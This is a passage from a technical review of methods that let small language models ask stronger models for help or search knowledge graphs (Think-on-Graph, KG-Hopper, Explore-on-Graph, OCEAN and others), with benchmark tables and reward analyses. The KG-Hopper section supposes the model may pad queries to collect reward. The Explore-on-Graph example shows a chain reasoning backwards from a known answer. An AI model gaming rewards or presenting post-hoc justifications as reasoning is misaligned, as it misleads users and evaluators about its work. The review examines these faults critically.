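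The researchers checked this with Qwen3-4B by drawing 64 new continuations from each of 160 states. In 76 states the first eight all failed, and in 28 of those at least one of the other 56 succeeded. So in more than a third of the apparent knowledge bottlenecks, the model could reach the answer unaided, though rarely. From these 28 states, hints still raised the success rate substantially, while doubts raised it only a little.

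This supports using the label as a practical guide to when more thinking is unlikely to help, but a value of zero doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

The format of the question matters too. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random would get all eight attempts wrong only 10% of the time. A value of zero on such a question usually means the model keeps choosing a wrong option, and a hint may work by dislodging a false belief.

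### Why size matters twice

The FlyBy researchers found that smaller models meet knowledge bottlenecks more often, as one would expect of models that store less, and also gain less from a hint when they get one. Other experiments make the second part less clear-cut. Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, gave three Llama models the opening part of a solution by a 70-billion-parameter model that got 98% of the same grade-school problems right. These are the results when the hint was 90% of the solution:

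| Model size | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with hint | Share of gap to the large model closed | Odds of a right answer multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 42.8% | 76.0% | 60% | 4.2 |
| 3 billion | 77.5% | 94.1% | 81% | 4.6 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 95.2% | 79% | 3.6 |

The smallest model gained the most points but closed the least of its gap, and by the odds there is little difference between the three. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a similar regularity over a much wider range of sizes. They showed models a varying part of a worked solution and fitted a curve whose simplest form is

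accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, H is the amount of hint, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Under this law a given amount of hint is worth a fixed increase in size, and it multiplies everybody's odds by the same factor. Larger models generally stayed ahead at every level of hint.

The gain from multiplying the odds by a given factor depends on the starting point. A factor of 4.2 takes a model from 30% to 64%, but one that starts at 1% only to 4%. A small model stuck on a hard problem usually starts near zero, which may largely explain why hints seem to help it less.

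Worked solutions to arithmetic problems are not retrieved facts, though. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested facts more directly, with Wikipedia passages and models of up to 8 billion parameters. When given a passage that contained the answer, Qwen2.5-7B got only 14.6% of the questions it had failed on its own, and smaller models did worse. It also lost 41.6% of the answers it had previously got right. As it had known 18.5% of the answers, the net effect of these ideal passages was

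0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = +4.2 points

With passages from an ordinary search system, the net effect was a loss of 3 points.

The 14.6% probably understates what the model can do with good evidence. Pandey counted a passage as ideal if it contained the answer's wording. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it had such a passage for 756 of 1,000 questions, so many of these passages presumably mentioned the answer without showing that it was correct. For example, a passage about another event in 1912 doesn't help with a question whose answer is 1912. Exact-match scoring also lowered the figure, which rises to about 21% if partial matches and wordy answers count.

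The lost answers suggest a risk in connecting a small model to a knowledge graph. Triplets can fill more gaps in a small model's knowledge than in a large one's, but irrelevant triplets may make it miss questions it could already answer. A triplet is much shorter than a passage and may be easier to use, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Learning when to ask

A model that can ask for help also has to judge when asking is worthwhile. If it has a probability p of being right alone, an expert is right with probability a, and asking loses w points, then asking raises its expected score when a − w is greater than p. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), asking lost 1.5 points and a correct answer earned one, so even asking a perfect expert left a model worse off than answering wrongly by itself. Seven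 open models, including Qwen3-4B, still asked between 21% and 94% of the time. When asking lost no points, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed how often they asked by less than six percentage points.

Untrained models are also bad at asking for help. In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) gave small models access to a stronger adviser. The models didn't consistently ask more often on harder problems, many of their questions left out information the adviser needed, and asking often lowered their accuracy. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for help on 20% of problems in an easier mathematics set and 85% of those in a hard competition.

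FlyBy trains Qwen3-4B in two stages to ask a stronger model for help. Qwen3-4B can send a question of up to 300 characters at any point in its chain and choose one of three levels of help, with a larger penalty for deeper levels. The stronger model receives only the question, not the problem, and is instructed to reply with facts, formulas or concepts but not the final answer.

The first stage is supervised. The researchers trained on the 95 rescues described above, but the model rarely asked a question, because the question is such a small part of a long chain. When they added examples that trained only the question, the model kept asking after it had its reply. So they also added examples of resuming the reasoning after a reply, and ordinary chains that needed no help. The final set had only 475 examples.

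The second stage is reinforcement learning with eight replies per problem. The researchers reward correct answers, but reduce the reward according to how many resources the reply used compared with the other seven. A heavy penalty sometimes discouraged correct replies that used more resources, so they chose a moderate one. The model learned to ask several questions in one chain, although every supervised example had only one question.

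The test set was 1,158 problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge that Qwen3-4B had solved in at most four of 16 attempts. The researchers drew fresh attempts for the scores below:

| System | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cost of eight attempts (US cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 21.2% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to search Wikipedia | 7.2% | 25.8% | 0.84 (without search costs) |
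| Qwen3-4B, one question before reasoning | 14.0% | 34.1% | 0.86 |
| FlyBy-4B, supervised stage only | 11.0% | 36.4% | 0.72 |
| FlyBy-4B | 16.9% | 46.0% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 41.6% | 2.04 |
| FlyBy-8B | 22.2% | 51.8% | 1.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.6% | 56.9% | 5.01 |

FlyBy-4B beat Qwen3-14B at pass@8 for a little over a third of the cost. It also cost less than Qwen3-4B alone, probably because a timely reply saves a long stretch of reasoning. But Qwen3-14B was better on a single attempt, which is what most users get. FlyBy-4B's lead at pass@8 is 4.3 points when the six benchmarks are weighted equally, but 3.4 points when every problem is.

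FlyBy-4B also scored 28.7% at pass@8 on problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B might have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

A more direct test examined the points where FlyBy-4B asked a question while working on 50 graduate-level problems. Allowing the question raised the value of the state by 5.3 points on average, while blocking it and making the model think for longer gained essentially nothing. The model therefore seems to have learned to ask when more reasoning of its own would not help. The replies don't simply contain the answers, since Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose only from 10.2% to 12.2% when it was given a reply with the problem but no chance to reason.

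### A stronger model is not a graph

In one medical problem, FlyBy-4B generated the question of what causes red blood cells to break down in patients with mechanical heart valves. The reply named leakage around the valve, the model then worked out which scan to order, and the number of successful continuations rose from 0 of 8 to 7 of 8. This resembles a lookup, and a triplet linking the two conditions might have worked as well. In a physics problem, the reply explained which area to use when calculating the drag on a cylinder. Two of eight continuations had already succeeded without it, so the reply probably helped the model recall a formula it had already learned.

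In both cases, the stronger model did work that a graph can't do. It interpreted a loosely worded question, decided what was relevant and put that information in a form the small model could use. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger model can also be wrong. The results are good evidence that relevant information can rescue a stuck chain, but they don't show that a graph would supply that information.

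Among the systems tested, the one trained to search Wikipedia came closest to looking up facts, and it improved on Qwen3-4B by less than five points. Its 2018 copy of Wikipedia may lack much of what graduate-level questions need. A knowledge graph can also lack needed facts, and a system that uses one must turn each gap in the reasoning into a search for particular nodes and links.

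## Following paths in a graph with Think-on-Graph

Think-on-Graph searches a knowledge graph one link at a time, and a language model picks which links to follow. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed it as an alternative to systems in which the model only translates the question into a database query. Such a query returns nothing if the graph lacks any relation the query uses, even when a nearby fact would have answered the question. Think-on-Graph needs no training, so it works with different models and graphs.

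### A two-hop question, step by step

The search's width is the number of paths it keeps at each step, and its depth is the largest number of links it may follow. For example, the search could use a width of 2 and a depth of 3 on the five-triplet graph about Mara Lind, with the question "When is the birthday of Mara Lind's coach?"

1. The model picks out the name "Mara Lind" from the question, and the program finds the matching node.
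2. The program lists the relations attached to that node, which are coach and club. The model scores each one between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to the question. The program keeps the best two, which here means both.
3. The program follows these relations to Tomas Reye and Northport Rovers. If a relation led to many entities, the model would score those too, and the program would again keep only two.
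4. The model reads the triplets found so far and judges whether they are enough, together with its own knowledge, to answer the question. They aren't.
5. The program lists the relations of Reye and the Rovers. The model prefers Reye's birthday and birthplace to the club's home town, and these two lead to 9 October and Aldby.
6. The model now judges that it has enough and answers "9 October".

The first link takes four calls to the model: one to choose relations, two to choose entities and one to judge whether to stop. The second link takes five, because the relations now come from two nodes. Writing the answer brings the total to ten. (The four calls to choose entities had nothing to decide, since each relation led to a single entity.) For a width of N and D links, the search needs at most

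2ND + D + 1

calls, not counting the one that picks out the names. That is 11 for N = 2 and D = 2, one more than above because this search began from a single node.

Sun and colleagues used a width and depth of 3, which allows up to 22 calls to the language model per question. They tested Think-on-Graph mainly on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions written for Freebase, a public graph with about 126 million triplets. In WebQSP, almost every answer is one or two links away from an entity in the question. CWQ is harder because its answers can be up to four links away and often must meet an extra condition. The search often stopped early, so it averaged 11.2 calls on WebQSP and 14.3 on CWQ.

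Most of the computation goes into the calls that choose relations and entities. When Sun and colleagues replaced these calls with BM25, a standard word-matching method, a question needed at most four calls, but accuracy on a sample of WebQSP fell from 76.2% to 58.7%. Accuracy was lower still, at 46.1%, when they kept only the single best path. The same model scored 62.0% with a chain of thought and no graph, so a search that is too narrow can be less accurate than not using the graph.

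If the search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough information, the model answers from its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the correct answers came from the model's knowledge alone and another 7% from both its knowledge and the graph. A correct answer from Think-on-Graph therefore may not have come from the graph.

### Plans and permitted tokens

In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) have the model plan the whole route before the search begins. For the question about the coach's birthday, the model would write the relation path coach → birthday. A program then starts at Mara Lind and fetches every path that follows those relations, and the model answers from those paths. If Lind changes coach, the same plan still works because it names relations, not people.

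A plan has to use the graph's own names for relations, which a model doesn't know in advance. Luo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the shortest paths between the entity in each training question and its known answer. This teaches the model the names, but it can also teach it the wrong route. Suppose a training question asks where Mara Lind's coach was born. The answer is Aldby, and the graph has two equally short paths to it:

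```
Mara Lind -> coach -> Tomas Reye -> birthplace -> Aldby
Mara Lind -> club -> Northport Rovers -> home town -> Aldby
```

The training method counts both as good plans, but the club path gives the right answer only by coincidence and will fail for a player whose coach was born somewhere else.

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) uses the graph earlier, while the model is writing. At each position, the model may choose only among tokens that continue a path in the graph. Suppose it has written "Mara Lind → coach →" and gives "Tomas" a probability of 2% and the names of famous coaches the other 98%. The only continuation in the graph is "Tomas", so the software sets every other probability to zero and the model writes that name.

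Think-on-Graph and Reasoning on Graphs fetch only facts that are in the graph, but the model can ignore them when it writes the answer, and a plan may not match any path. The token rule prevents the model from writing a path that isn't in the graph. But none of the three methods guarantees that the path answers the question. For example, "Mara Lind → club → Northport Rovers" passes every check but doesn't answer a question about a birthday.

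In an example from Luo and colleagues, a question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. Their plan correctly leads from the series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then to the team's stadium, but the graph lists two, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The model chose Busch Stadium, the right answer. When Luo and colleagues skipped this last choice and counted every entity the paths reached as an answer, 18.9% of the answers on CWQ were correct. Letting the model choose raised this to 57.7%, although the share of all correct answers that it found fell from 67.9% to 58.2%.

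### Where the search goes wrong

All of these methods start from a node, so they depend on entity linking, where the difficult part is usually deciding which node a name refers to. To answer one CWQ question, a model has to name the home state of the team whose fight song is "Renegade". Without a graph, the model took Renegade for the mascot of the Florida State Seminoles and answered Florida, but the song belongs to the Pittsburgh Steelers. If a linking program made the same mistake, the search would start from the mascot's node, and every path from there would exist in the graph but be irrelevant to the question.

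Errors in linking multiply with errors in the search. If linking is right 90% of the time, and each of two search steps keeps the right branch 90% of the time, the system keeps the right path in 73% of cases, compared with 81% when it is given the correct node. Luo and colleagues supply the correct node, as many other evaluations do, so their scores leave out the linking errors that a real system would make.

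Early pruning is a problem for questions with many intermediate entities. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a question asking for American directors who have worked with a winner of the Best Actor Oscar. A search with a width of 3 finds 97 winning actors, keeps three and can no longer reach any director who worked only with the other 94. The model has little information for choosing the three, because the search has not yet reached the directors. Some Freebase nodes have only a code instead of a readable name, so the model can't identify the actor.

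Compositional Chain-of-Relations prunes relations but not entities. It builds the chain award winner → worked with and runs it as a single query covering all 97 actors. A second chain checks each director's nationality in the graph. Think-on-Graph would rely on the model's memory for this check, so it might wrongly count the British director Tom Hooper as American.

Another question asks which of the athlete Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". Think-on-Graph used 32 calls and answered "University of Washington", which is not a team. The new system used six calls. It found eight teams and kept the one with that song, Washington Huskies football.

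A missing triplet is harder to handle. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question depended on the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra, but the graph had no "majority party" relation. Think-on-Graph found the triplet (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model supplied Albanese's party from memory. Similarly, the graph linked "Renegade" to the Steelers, and the model added that they play in Pennsylvania.

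This works only because these facts are famous enough to be in the graph. If the graph lacked Tomas Reye's birthday, Think-on-Graph would search to its maximum depth and the model would then guess. The plan coach → birthday would match no path in the graph, and the token rule would make the model write some other path. The problem is worse when the graph is small. In He and colleagues' tests of GIVE, Think-on-Graph did very badly on a graph of 135 nodes.

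A triplet can also be out of date. When asked for the Philadelphia Phillies' spring training stadium, Think-on-Graph followed a correct path to "Bright House Field", an old name, while the model on its own gave the newer name, Spectrum Field. Sun and colleagues point out that because the path is visible, a person can find and correct the faulty triplet, which is much harder to do with a fact stored in a model's weights.

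### Scores from 2023 and 2026

The usual measure on WebQSP and CWQ is Hits@1, the percentage of questions for which the system's top answer is correct. These are the results that the developers of each system published:

| System | Language model | WebQSP | CWQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought, no graph (2023) | GPT-3.5 | 62.2 | 38.8 |
| Think-on-Graph (2023) | GPT-3.5 | 76.2 | 58.9 |
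| Chain of thought, no graph (2023) | GPT-4 | 67.3 | 46.0 |
| Think-on-Graph (2023) | GPT-4 | 82.6 | 69.5 |
| Reasoning on Graphs (2023) | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 85.7 | 62.6 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations (2026) | GPT-3.5 | 85.1 | 66.0 |
| Chain-of-Decomposition (2026) | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 86.5 | 77.4 |

The Think-on-Graph rows show the better of its two versions on each test. One version picks entities at random, which nearly halves the maximum number of calls with little loss of accuracy.

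The graph helped most on CWQ, where it added about 20 points for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2023, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the graph worked better on WebQSP than prompting GPT-4 to search it, but worse on CWQ.

Zhang, Gao and Lu (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs for Knowledge Base Question Answering by Chain-of-Decomposition*, got the highest scores in the table by giving the language model less to do. A small trained model picks out the relevant relations, and fixed rules join the resulting triplets into paths. The language model then accepts or rejects each path. It also writes a formal query, and the system uses the result if the query runs. Like Luo and colleagues, they assume that the entities in the question and its answers are known to be in the graph.

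Hits@1 gives full credit for one right answer, even when a question has twenty. The F1 score also accounts for missing and wrong answers, and progress on it is less clear. Chain-of-Decomposition scored 65.7 on CWQ, below the 68.5 that Zhang and colleagues list for HGNet, a 2022 system that uses no large language model. Papers also define Hits@1 differently. Liu and colleagues count a question as correct if any predicted answer is right, which is more generous than counting only the top one.

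Using a better language model now improves scores only slightly. On CWQ, Compositional Chain-of-Relations scored 66.0 with GPT-3.5 and 67.0 with the much newer GPT-4.1-mini. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, GPT-5.4-mini scored only 1.8 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini. The search probably causes many of the remaining errors, and faults in the test questions cause others.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much of each answer came from the graph. They gave one point when the search produced the answer on its own, half a point when the model had to add its own knowledge to partial results, and nothing when the model answered from memory. With GPT-4.1-mini on CWQ, Think-on-Graph averaged 30% and the new system 69%. The score measures only whether the system used the graph, so an answer from an irrelevant path could still earn a full point.

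Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to pruning in *STEM*. They turn the question into a small graph and look for a part of the knowledge graph with the same shape, so the whole question guides the search from the start. They report the best results so far on several multi-hop tests.

### How much to fetch

Fetching more triplets makes the answer more likely to be among them, but it also gives the model more irrelevant text. When Luo and colleagues gave their model randomly chosen paths, its F1 on WebQSP fell to 35.2, from 49.7 with no paths. On CWQ, random paths helped slightly. Liu and colleagues found that letting their system follow up to five links lowered its accuracy on CWQ from 67.0% to 64.7%, because no CWQ question needed more than four.

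The pieces also have to fit together. Six and colleagues tested this with DAGR, which splits a question into simpler ones and fetches a few nodes and links for each. It ranks every node and link in the graph by a weighted average of two similarities:

score = w × (similarity to the simpler question) + (1 − w) × (similarity to the whole question)

Putting more weight on the simpler questions made the fetched graph contain the exact answer more often, but also made it sparser and sometimes split it into separate pieces. Putting more weight on the whole question made the graph denser and better connected, but it contained the answer less often. Connected graphs generally led to better answers, and accuracy was highest when both similarities had substantial weight. The 2026 version of the study is named after this trade-off: *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (Six,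 de Chalendar and Dufraisse, 2026). The researchers chose weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the study's description and its printed formula disagree about which similarity gets the larger one.

DAGR fetches three nodes and five links for each simpler question. Increasing this to five nodes and seven links helped larger models only marginally. With Llama 2 13B, DAGR scored 58.1 on CWQ using an average of 4.8 calls. Think-on-Graph scored 57.6 with Llama 2 70B and needs several times as many calls, with published averages on CWQ ranging from 14.3 to 22.6. Part of the variation in those averages probably comes from later tests that allowed a deeper search.

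Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to pick relations, and its top five results included the right path for 90% of CWQ questions. Sentence-BERT, a general program for comparing the meanings of texts, did so for 9%. Taking the top twenty results instead raised these figures to 95% and 33%, so training helped far more than quadrupling the number of results. However, training requires example questions for that particular graph.

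Another option is to let the model decide how much to fetch as it goes. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues, 2025) compared this with an automatic search that lists and prunes relations and entities, much like Think-on-Graph. Both approaches were tested on GRBench, a set of questions about graphs in fields such as healthcare and literature. The questions don't identify the nodes they refer to, so both approaches had to find them. In the first approach, the model could search for a node by its description, read one of a node's features, list its neighbours or count them at each step. This generally worked better than the automatic search, and results improved when the model was allowed more steps.

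## Models trained to search a graph

Think-on-Graph calls a language model about a dozen times per question without changing its weights. *KG-Hopper* (Wang and Yu, 2026) instead trains a 7-billion-parameter model to search a graph within a single chain of thought. The model chooses what to look up, reads the result and keeps writing, so each step can take everything before it into account.

One of their example questions asks for the official flower of the area that Tropical Storm Fabio affected. If the graph has no entry for the yellow hibiscus, the correct answer, a step-by-step search may settle on Mexico and return its national flower, with little chance of going back. A model that reasons in one long chain can drop Mexico partway through and try another entity.

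### The query tool and the training examples

When the model writes an entity's name between two search markers, software pauses generation and looks up that entity in the graph. It lists all the relations attached to the node, follows the ones most relevant to the question, and adds the resulting triplets to the text. For "What books did J.K. Rowling write?", the relations include works written, place of birth and nationality, and the software follows the first. To find the birthday of Mara Lind's coach, the model would search for Lind, read that the coach is Tomas Reye, search for Reye and read the date. Each test question comes with its starting node, as in Reasoning on Graphs.

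Training begins with 500 example chains that a stronger model wrote. One includes a statement that specific knowledge of Utah's time zone is missing, followed by a search for Utah that returns Mountain Time. A 7-billion-parameter model can very probably give Utah's time zone without searching, so examples like this teach it to search whether or not it needs to.

Wang and Yu then apply GRPO to 2,000 questions from eight question sets, with 16 replies per question. After the first pass they drop the one-hop questions, because nearly all replies to these get the same high reward and GRPO learns only from differences in reward. They also leave the fetched triplets out of the training signal, so that the model doesn't learn to write triplets itself.

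### What the four rewards pay for

The total reward is the sum of four parts:

- Retrieval: 0.5 points per query, up to a maximum of 0.8.
- Format: 0.5 points if the thinking, search and answer markers all appear in the right order.
- Reasoning: a score between 0 and 1 from Llama 3.3 70B, which reads the whole chain.
- Final answer: 1 point if a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, finds that the answer matches the answer key.

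The first query therefore earns 0.5 points, the second 0.3 and the third nothing, whether or not they are useful. On a one-hop question, a reply that searches twice scores 0.3 points more than an equally good reply that searches once, although the second search was unnecessary.

The rewards can even favour a wrong answer. Suppose one reply recalls the right answer without searching, while another searches twice and gets it wrong, and both get the same reasoning score r:

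right, no search: 0 + 0 + r + 1 = r + 1.0

wrong, two searches: 0.8 + 0.5 + r + 0 = r + 1.3

The first reply also loses the format points because it has no search markers. A reply that searches twice and answers correctly earns r + 2.3, so the model should mostly learn to do both. But if a group has no such reply, GRPO favours the wrong reply.

Rewarding queries makes sense because a small model that relies on its memory will fail on rare facts, but the reward made little difference here. When Wang and Yu removed it, accuracy fell by less than a point on seven question sets and rose slightly on the eighth, probably because the 500 examples had already taught the model to search. The number of queries rose during training, which they interpret as a sign of more complex reasoning. The model could also have been adding unnecessary queries to earn the reward, and they report only accuracy for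 the version trained without it, so the query counts can't be compared. Dropping the one-hop questions should at least limit unnecessary queries, since a second query is most often wasted on those.

The reasoning reward has a different weakness, because the 70-billion-parameter judge sees the triplets the model fetched but has to assess the rest of the chain from its own knowledge. This matters most when the graph lacks a fact, because Wang and Yu then allow the model to rely on its memory and infer a plausible answer. If Reye's birthday were missing from the graph, a well-argued wrong guess could still get a high reasoning score, and only the answer key would show that it was wrong.

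Removing the reasoning reward lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 3.1 points, and removing the answer reward lowered it by 3.3 to 9.8 points. (Wang and Yu's discussion calls the reasoning reward the most important, but their numbers favour the answer reward.)

They also tried training without the answer key, letting GPT-4o decide from its own knowledge whether an answer was right, and accuracy fell by 2.6 to 9.4 points. On CWQ, where GPT-4o alone answers 42% of questions correctly, rewarding answers based on its verdicts raised accuracy by only 1.5 points over training with no answer reward. On Creak, a set of claims to mark true or false, GPT-4o alone gets 91% right, and using its verdicts raised accuracy by 7.2 points. The other question sets fit this pattern less neatly, but a model can't reliably judge answers that depend on facts it doesn't know.

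### KG-Hopper against prompted models

These Hits@1 scores come from Wang and Yu's tests. GrailQA is designed to include test questions with relations and combinations of relations that don't appear in its training questions.

| System | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no graph | 31.3 | 47.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to use the graph | 44.8 | 72.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training only | 51.8 | 74.8 | 46.2 |
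| KG-Hopper (Qwen2.5-7B) | 61.1 | 83.2 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to use the graph | 44.0 | 81.9 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to use the graph | 54.4 | 84.4 | 60.0 |

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on CWQ by 16 points, and more than half of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The trained model also beat a prompted model ten times its size on CWQ. On GrailQA it scored below both larger models, so the training seems to help less with unfamiliar relations.

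The comparison leaves out some strong competitors. Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 did better than KG-Hopper on CWQ, and Reasoning on Graphs did slightly better on both CWQ and WebQSP, using an older model of the same size.

### Going back when a path fails

A month later, the same researchers published a successor, *KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026). It keeps the single chain and the query tool but drops the reasoning judge, so the reward has only three parts. The model can also backtrack. If it has followed nodes 1, 2, 4 and 5 and finds that node 5 leads nowhere, it can call the tool with a backtracking option. The tool returns to node 4 and looks for another entity there, then to node 2 if that fails. To teach the model when to backtrack, the researchers inserted errors into correct chains, followed each error with its correction, and trained it on these chains.

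The tool also ranks entities better. A small neural network scores each entity using the facts attached to it, because the name alone gives little indication of whether the entity is relevant.

Wang and Yu compared the system with a pipeline modelled on Think-on-Graph that ran on the same language models:

| Language model | Test | Pipeline | Single chain | Single chain with backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
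| Llama 3.1 8B | CWQ | 58.9 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebQSP | 79.2 | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | CWQ | 67.7 | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | WebQSP | 82.1 | 91.9 | 93.2 |

Backtracking added one to three points. The larger gain, from the pipeline to the single chain, probably comes partly from reinforcement learning, which the single-chain model had gone through and the pipeline's model apparently hadn't.

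Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.2 on CWQ as part of KG-Hopper and 69.3 in Wang and Yu's experiments, but some of that gain may come from GPT-4o, a much larger model that helped the tool choose entities in the main experiments. Wang and Yu say their other experiments used no outside models, yet these and the main comparison report the same 78.1 for Qwen3 30B, so GPT-4o's contribution is unclear. They also list one set of results on the Wikidata graph under both a 7-billion-parameter model and the 30-billion-parameter one.

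Prompting large models still gave better results on some tests. A system that calls GPT-4 many times per question scored 82.2 on CWQ, and Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 scored 81.4 on GrailQA, against 76.9 for KG-Reasoner.

### Looking for unfamiliar paths

A model trained on example paths may miss answers that lie at the end of a different kind of path. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, give the example of finding people connected with Google who live in London:

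```
Google -> employee -> Carol -> lives in -> London
Google -> employee -> Bob -> colleague -> John -> resides at -> London
Google -> subsidiary -> YouTube -> employee -> Alice -> lives in -> London
```

The first path is the common pattern, and a model that has learned only that pattern will stop at Carol. Yan and colleagues therefore reward the F1 score of the whole answer list. If all three people are correct answers, a reply that names only Carol has an F1 of 0.5. A reply that also names Alice has an F1 of 0.8, so GRPO favours replies that follow the less familiar path as well.

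A second reward is the share of triplets on known good paths that the chain mentions. To find these paths, a program lists every path up to a maximum length between the question's entities and the known answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rejects paths that reach the answer by coincidence, which addresses a weakness of the shortest paths in Reasoning on Graphs. Neither reward gives credit for novelty itself, so a path that isn't on the list earns points only through the answers it adds.

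Explore-on-Graph puts a piece of the graph in the prompt, and the model searches that text instead of using a query tool. This makes the task easier than KG-Hopper's, so the scores aren't comparable.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the system averaged 82.6 on CWQ over three training runs, compared with 70.5 after supervised training alone. The main comparison lists 86.6, which doesn't match this average. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78.7. GPT-5 scored 74.1 with the same prompts, though it had no training on these question sets. On WebQSP, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.1. The F1 reward alone accounted for most of the gain, and adding the path reward raised scores by 1.1 points on CWQ and 2.6 on WebQSP.

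Explore-on-Graph's advantage was largest on long paths. On CWQ questions that need four or more links, it scored 76.8 and Graph-constrained Reasoning scored 47.7. On one-link questions, the scores were 83.5 and 79.0. Yan and colleagues also trained on one question set and tested on another, and the version trained with reinforcement learning did better than the supervised one. These results support the claim that the system copes with less familiar questions.

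Their main worked example is much weaker evidence. The question asks for the country with ISO number 736 that imports from Japan, and the graph has no ISO numbers. The chain reaches the right answer, Sudan, but it calls Sudan the correct answer partway through and later includes the line "My reasoning must lead to Sudan." The model may have recalled the number, or the answer may have leaked into its prompt. Either way, the model started from the answer and looked for a path to it.

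### The graph as a source of training material

Two other systems use a graph only during training. In *Chain-of-Knowledge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted general rules from Wikidata5M, a graph with millions of entities. A rule might be that a player lives in the home town of their club. To check it, a program counts the cases where a player has a club and the club has a home town, then calculates the share in which the player lives there. If the player lives there in 1,300 of 2,000 cases, the rule's confidence is 65%. The researchers kept the 203 two-hop rules that had at least 1,000 cases and a confidence above 60%, and chained these into longer rules. Chaining adds uncertainty, because if two independent rules each hold 60% of the time, both hold only 36% of the time.

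GPT-3.5 then turned cases of each rule into questions with worked chains of reasoning. A model trained on these applied familiar rules even when it had no facts to support them, a problem Zhang and colleagues call rule overfitting. They therefore added examples in which the chain starts with one rule, then switches to another because a supporting fact is missing.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced all names with invented ones and trained the supporting facts into the model first. Mistral 7B answered about 5% of questions correctly with an ordinary chain of thought and about 20% after training, including on rules it hadn't practised. With real names, the score rose from 0% to 27% on practised rules and 22% on new ones. It started at 0% because the researchers had kept only questions whose supporting facts the model knew but whose answer it didn't.

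These models learn to derive facts from ones they have already stored.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OCEAN*, use a graph to score chains. They sample paths from Wikidata5M, have GPT-4 put them into words, and train GPT2-Medium, a small model from 2019, on about 6,000 of the resulting questions and answers. They then freeze this small model and use it to score another model's chains:

score = average over tokens of (p / q) × log p₀

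Here p is the probability the model in training gives the token, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. The value of q is the small model's probability for tokens that name an entity or relation in the graph, and p₀ for all other tokens. If p and p₀ are both 0.5, a name contributes −0.69 if the small model also gives it 0.5, but −6.9 if the small model gives it 0.05. Training therefore steers the model away from names to which the small model gives a low probability. No step compares a statement with an actual triplet, so a chain can score well and still be false.

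Wu and colleagues found modest gains in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With supporting passages in the prompt, accuracy on the multi-hop set HotpotQA changed by between −0.1 and +3.0 points, and on StrategyQA it fell for all four models. Average accuracy on five everyday-knowledge tests rose from 57% to 62% for the smallest model and changed by less than a point for the others, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the answers to CWQ questions cut it to about 31% for two of the four.

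### When the graph changes after training

If Mara Lind gets a new coach and somebody updates the triplet, KG-Hopper and KG-Reasoner can find the new coach without retraining, because they fetch triplets when the question arrives. They are more exposed to changes in the kinds of relation the graph records. KG-Reasoner's ranking network learned from the old graph and may rank a new relation too low. Both systems can also fall back on an outdated answer from memory when a link is missing. Wang and Yu acknowledge that KG-Reasoner doesn't handle missing or wrong links.

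Explore-on-Graph also reads the new triplet if its prompt is built from the current graph. It learned which relations to follow during training, and what it learned may suit a reorganised graph less well. Among the five papers, the tests across question sets come closest to measuring this, because the sets draw on different graphs.

Chain-of-Knowledge loses more because the model takes Lind's club from its weights. The rule linking clubs to home towns may hold for years, but if Lind changes clubs, the model will apply that rule to an outdated fact and name the wrong town. Only new training or a correction in the prompt would fix the error.

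OCEAN's frozen scoring model also goes out of date. It would probably give the new coach's name a low probability, so further training with it could push the main model away from a correct chain. To update the system, the developers would have to sample new paths, retrain the scoring model and then retrain the main model.

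## Inferring missing links with GIVE

Think-on-Graph and the trained search systems work when the graph has a path to the answer, and they rely on the model's memory when it doesn't. GIVE (Graph Inspired Veracity Extrapolation; He et al., ICML 2025) needs no training and is meant for graphs that lack most of the links a question needs. It finds nodes similar to the entities in the question, collects the relations between those nodes, and prompts the model to judge whether the same relations hold for the entities.

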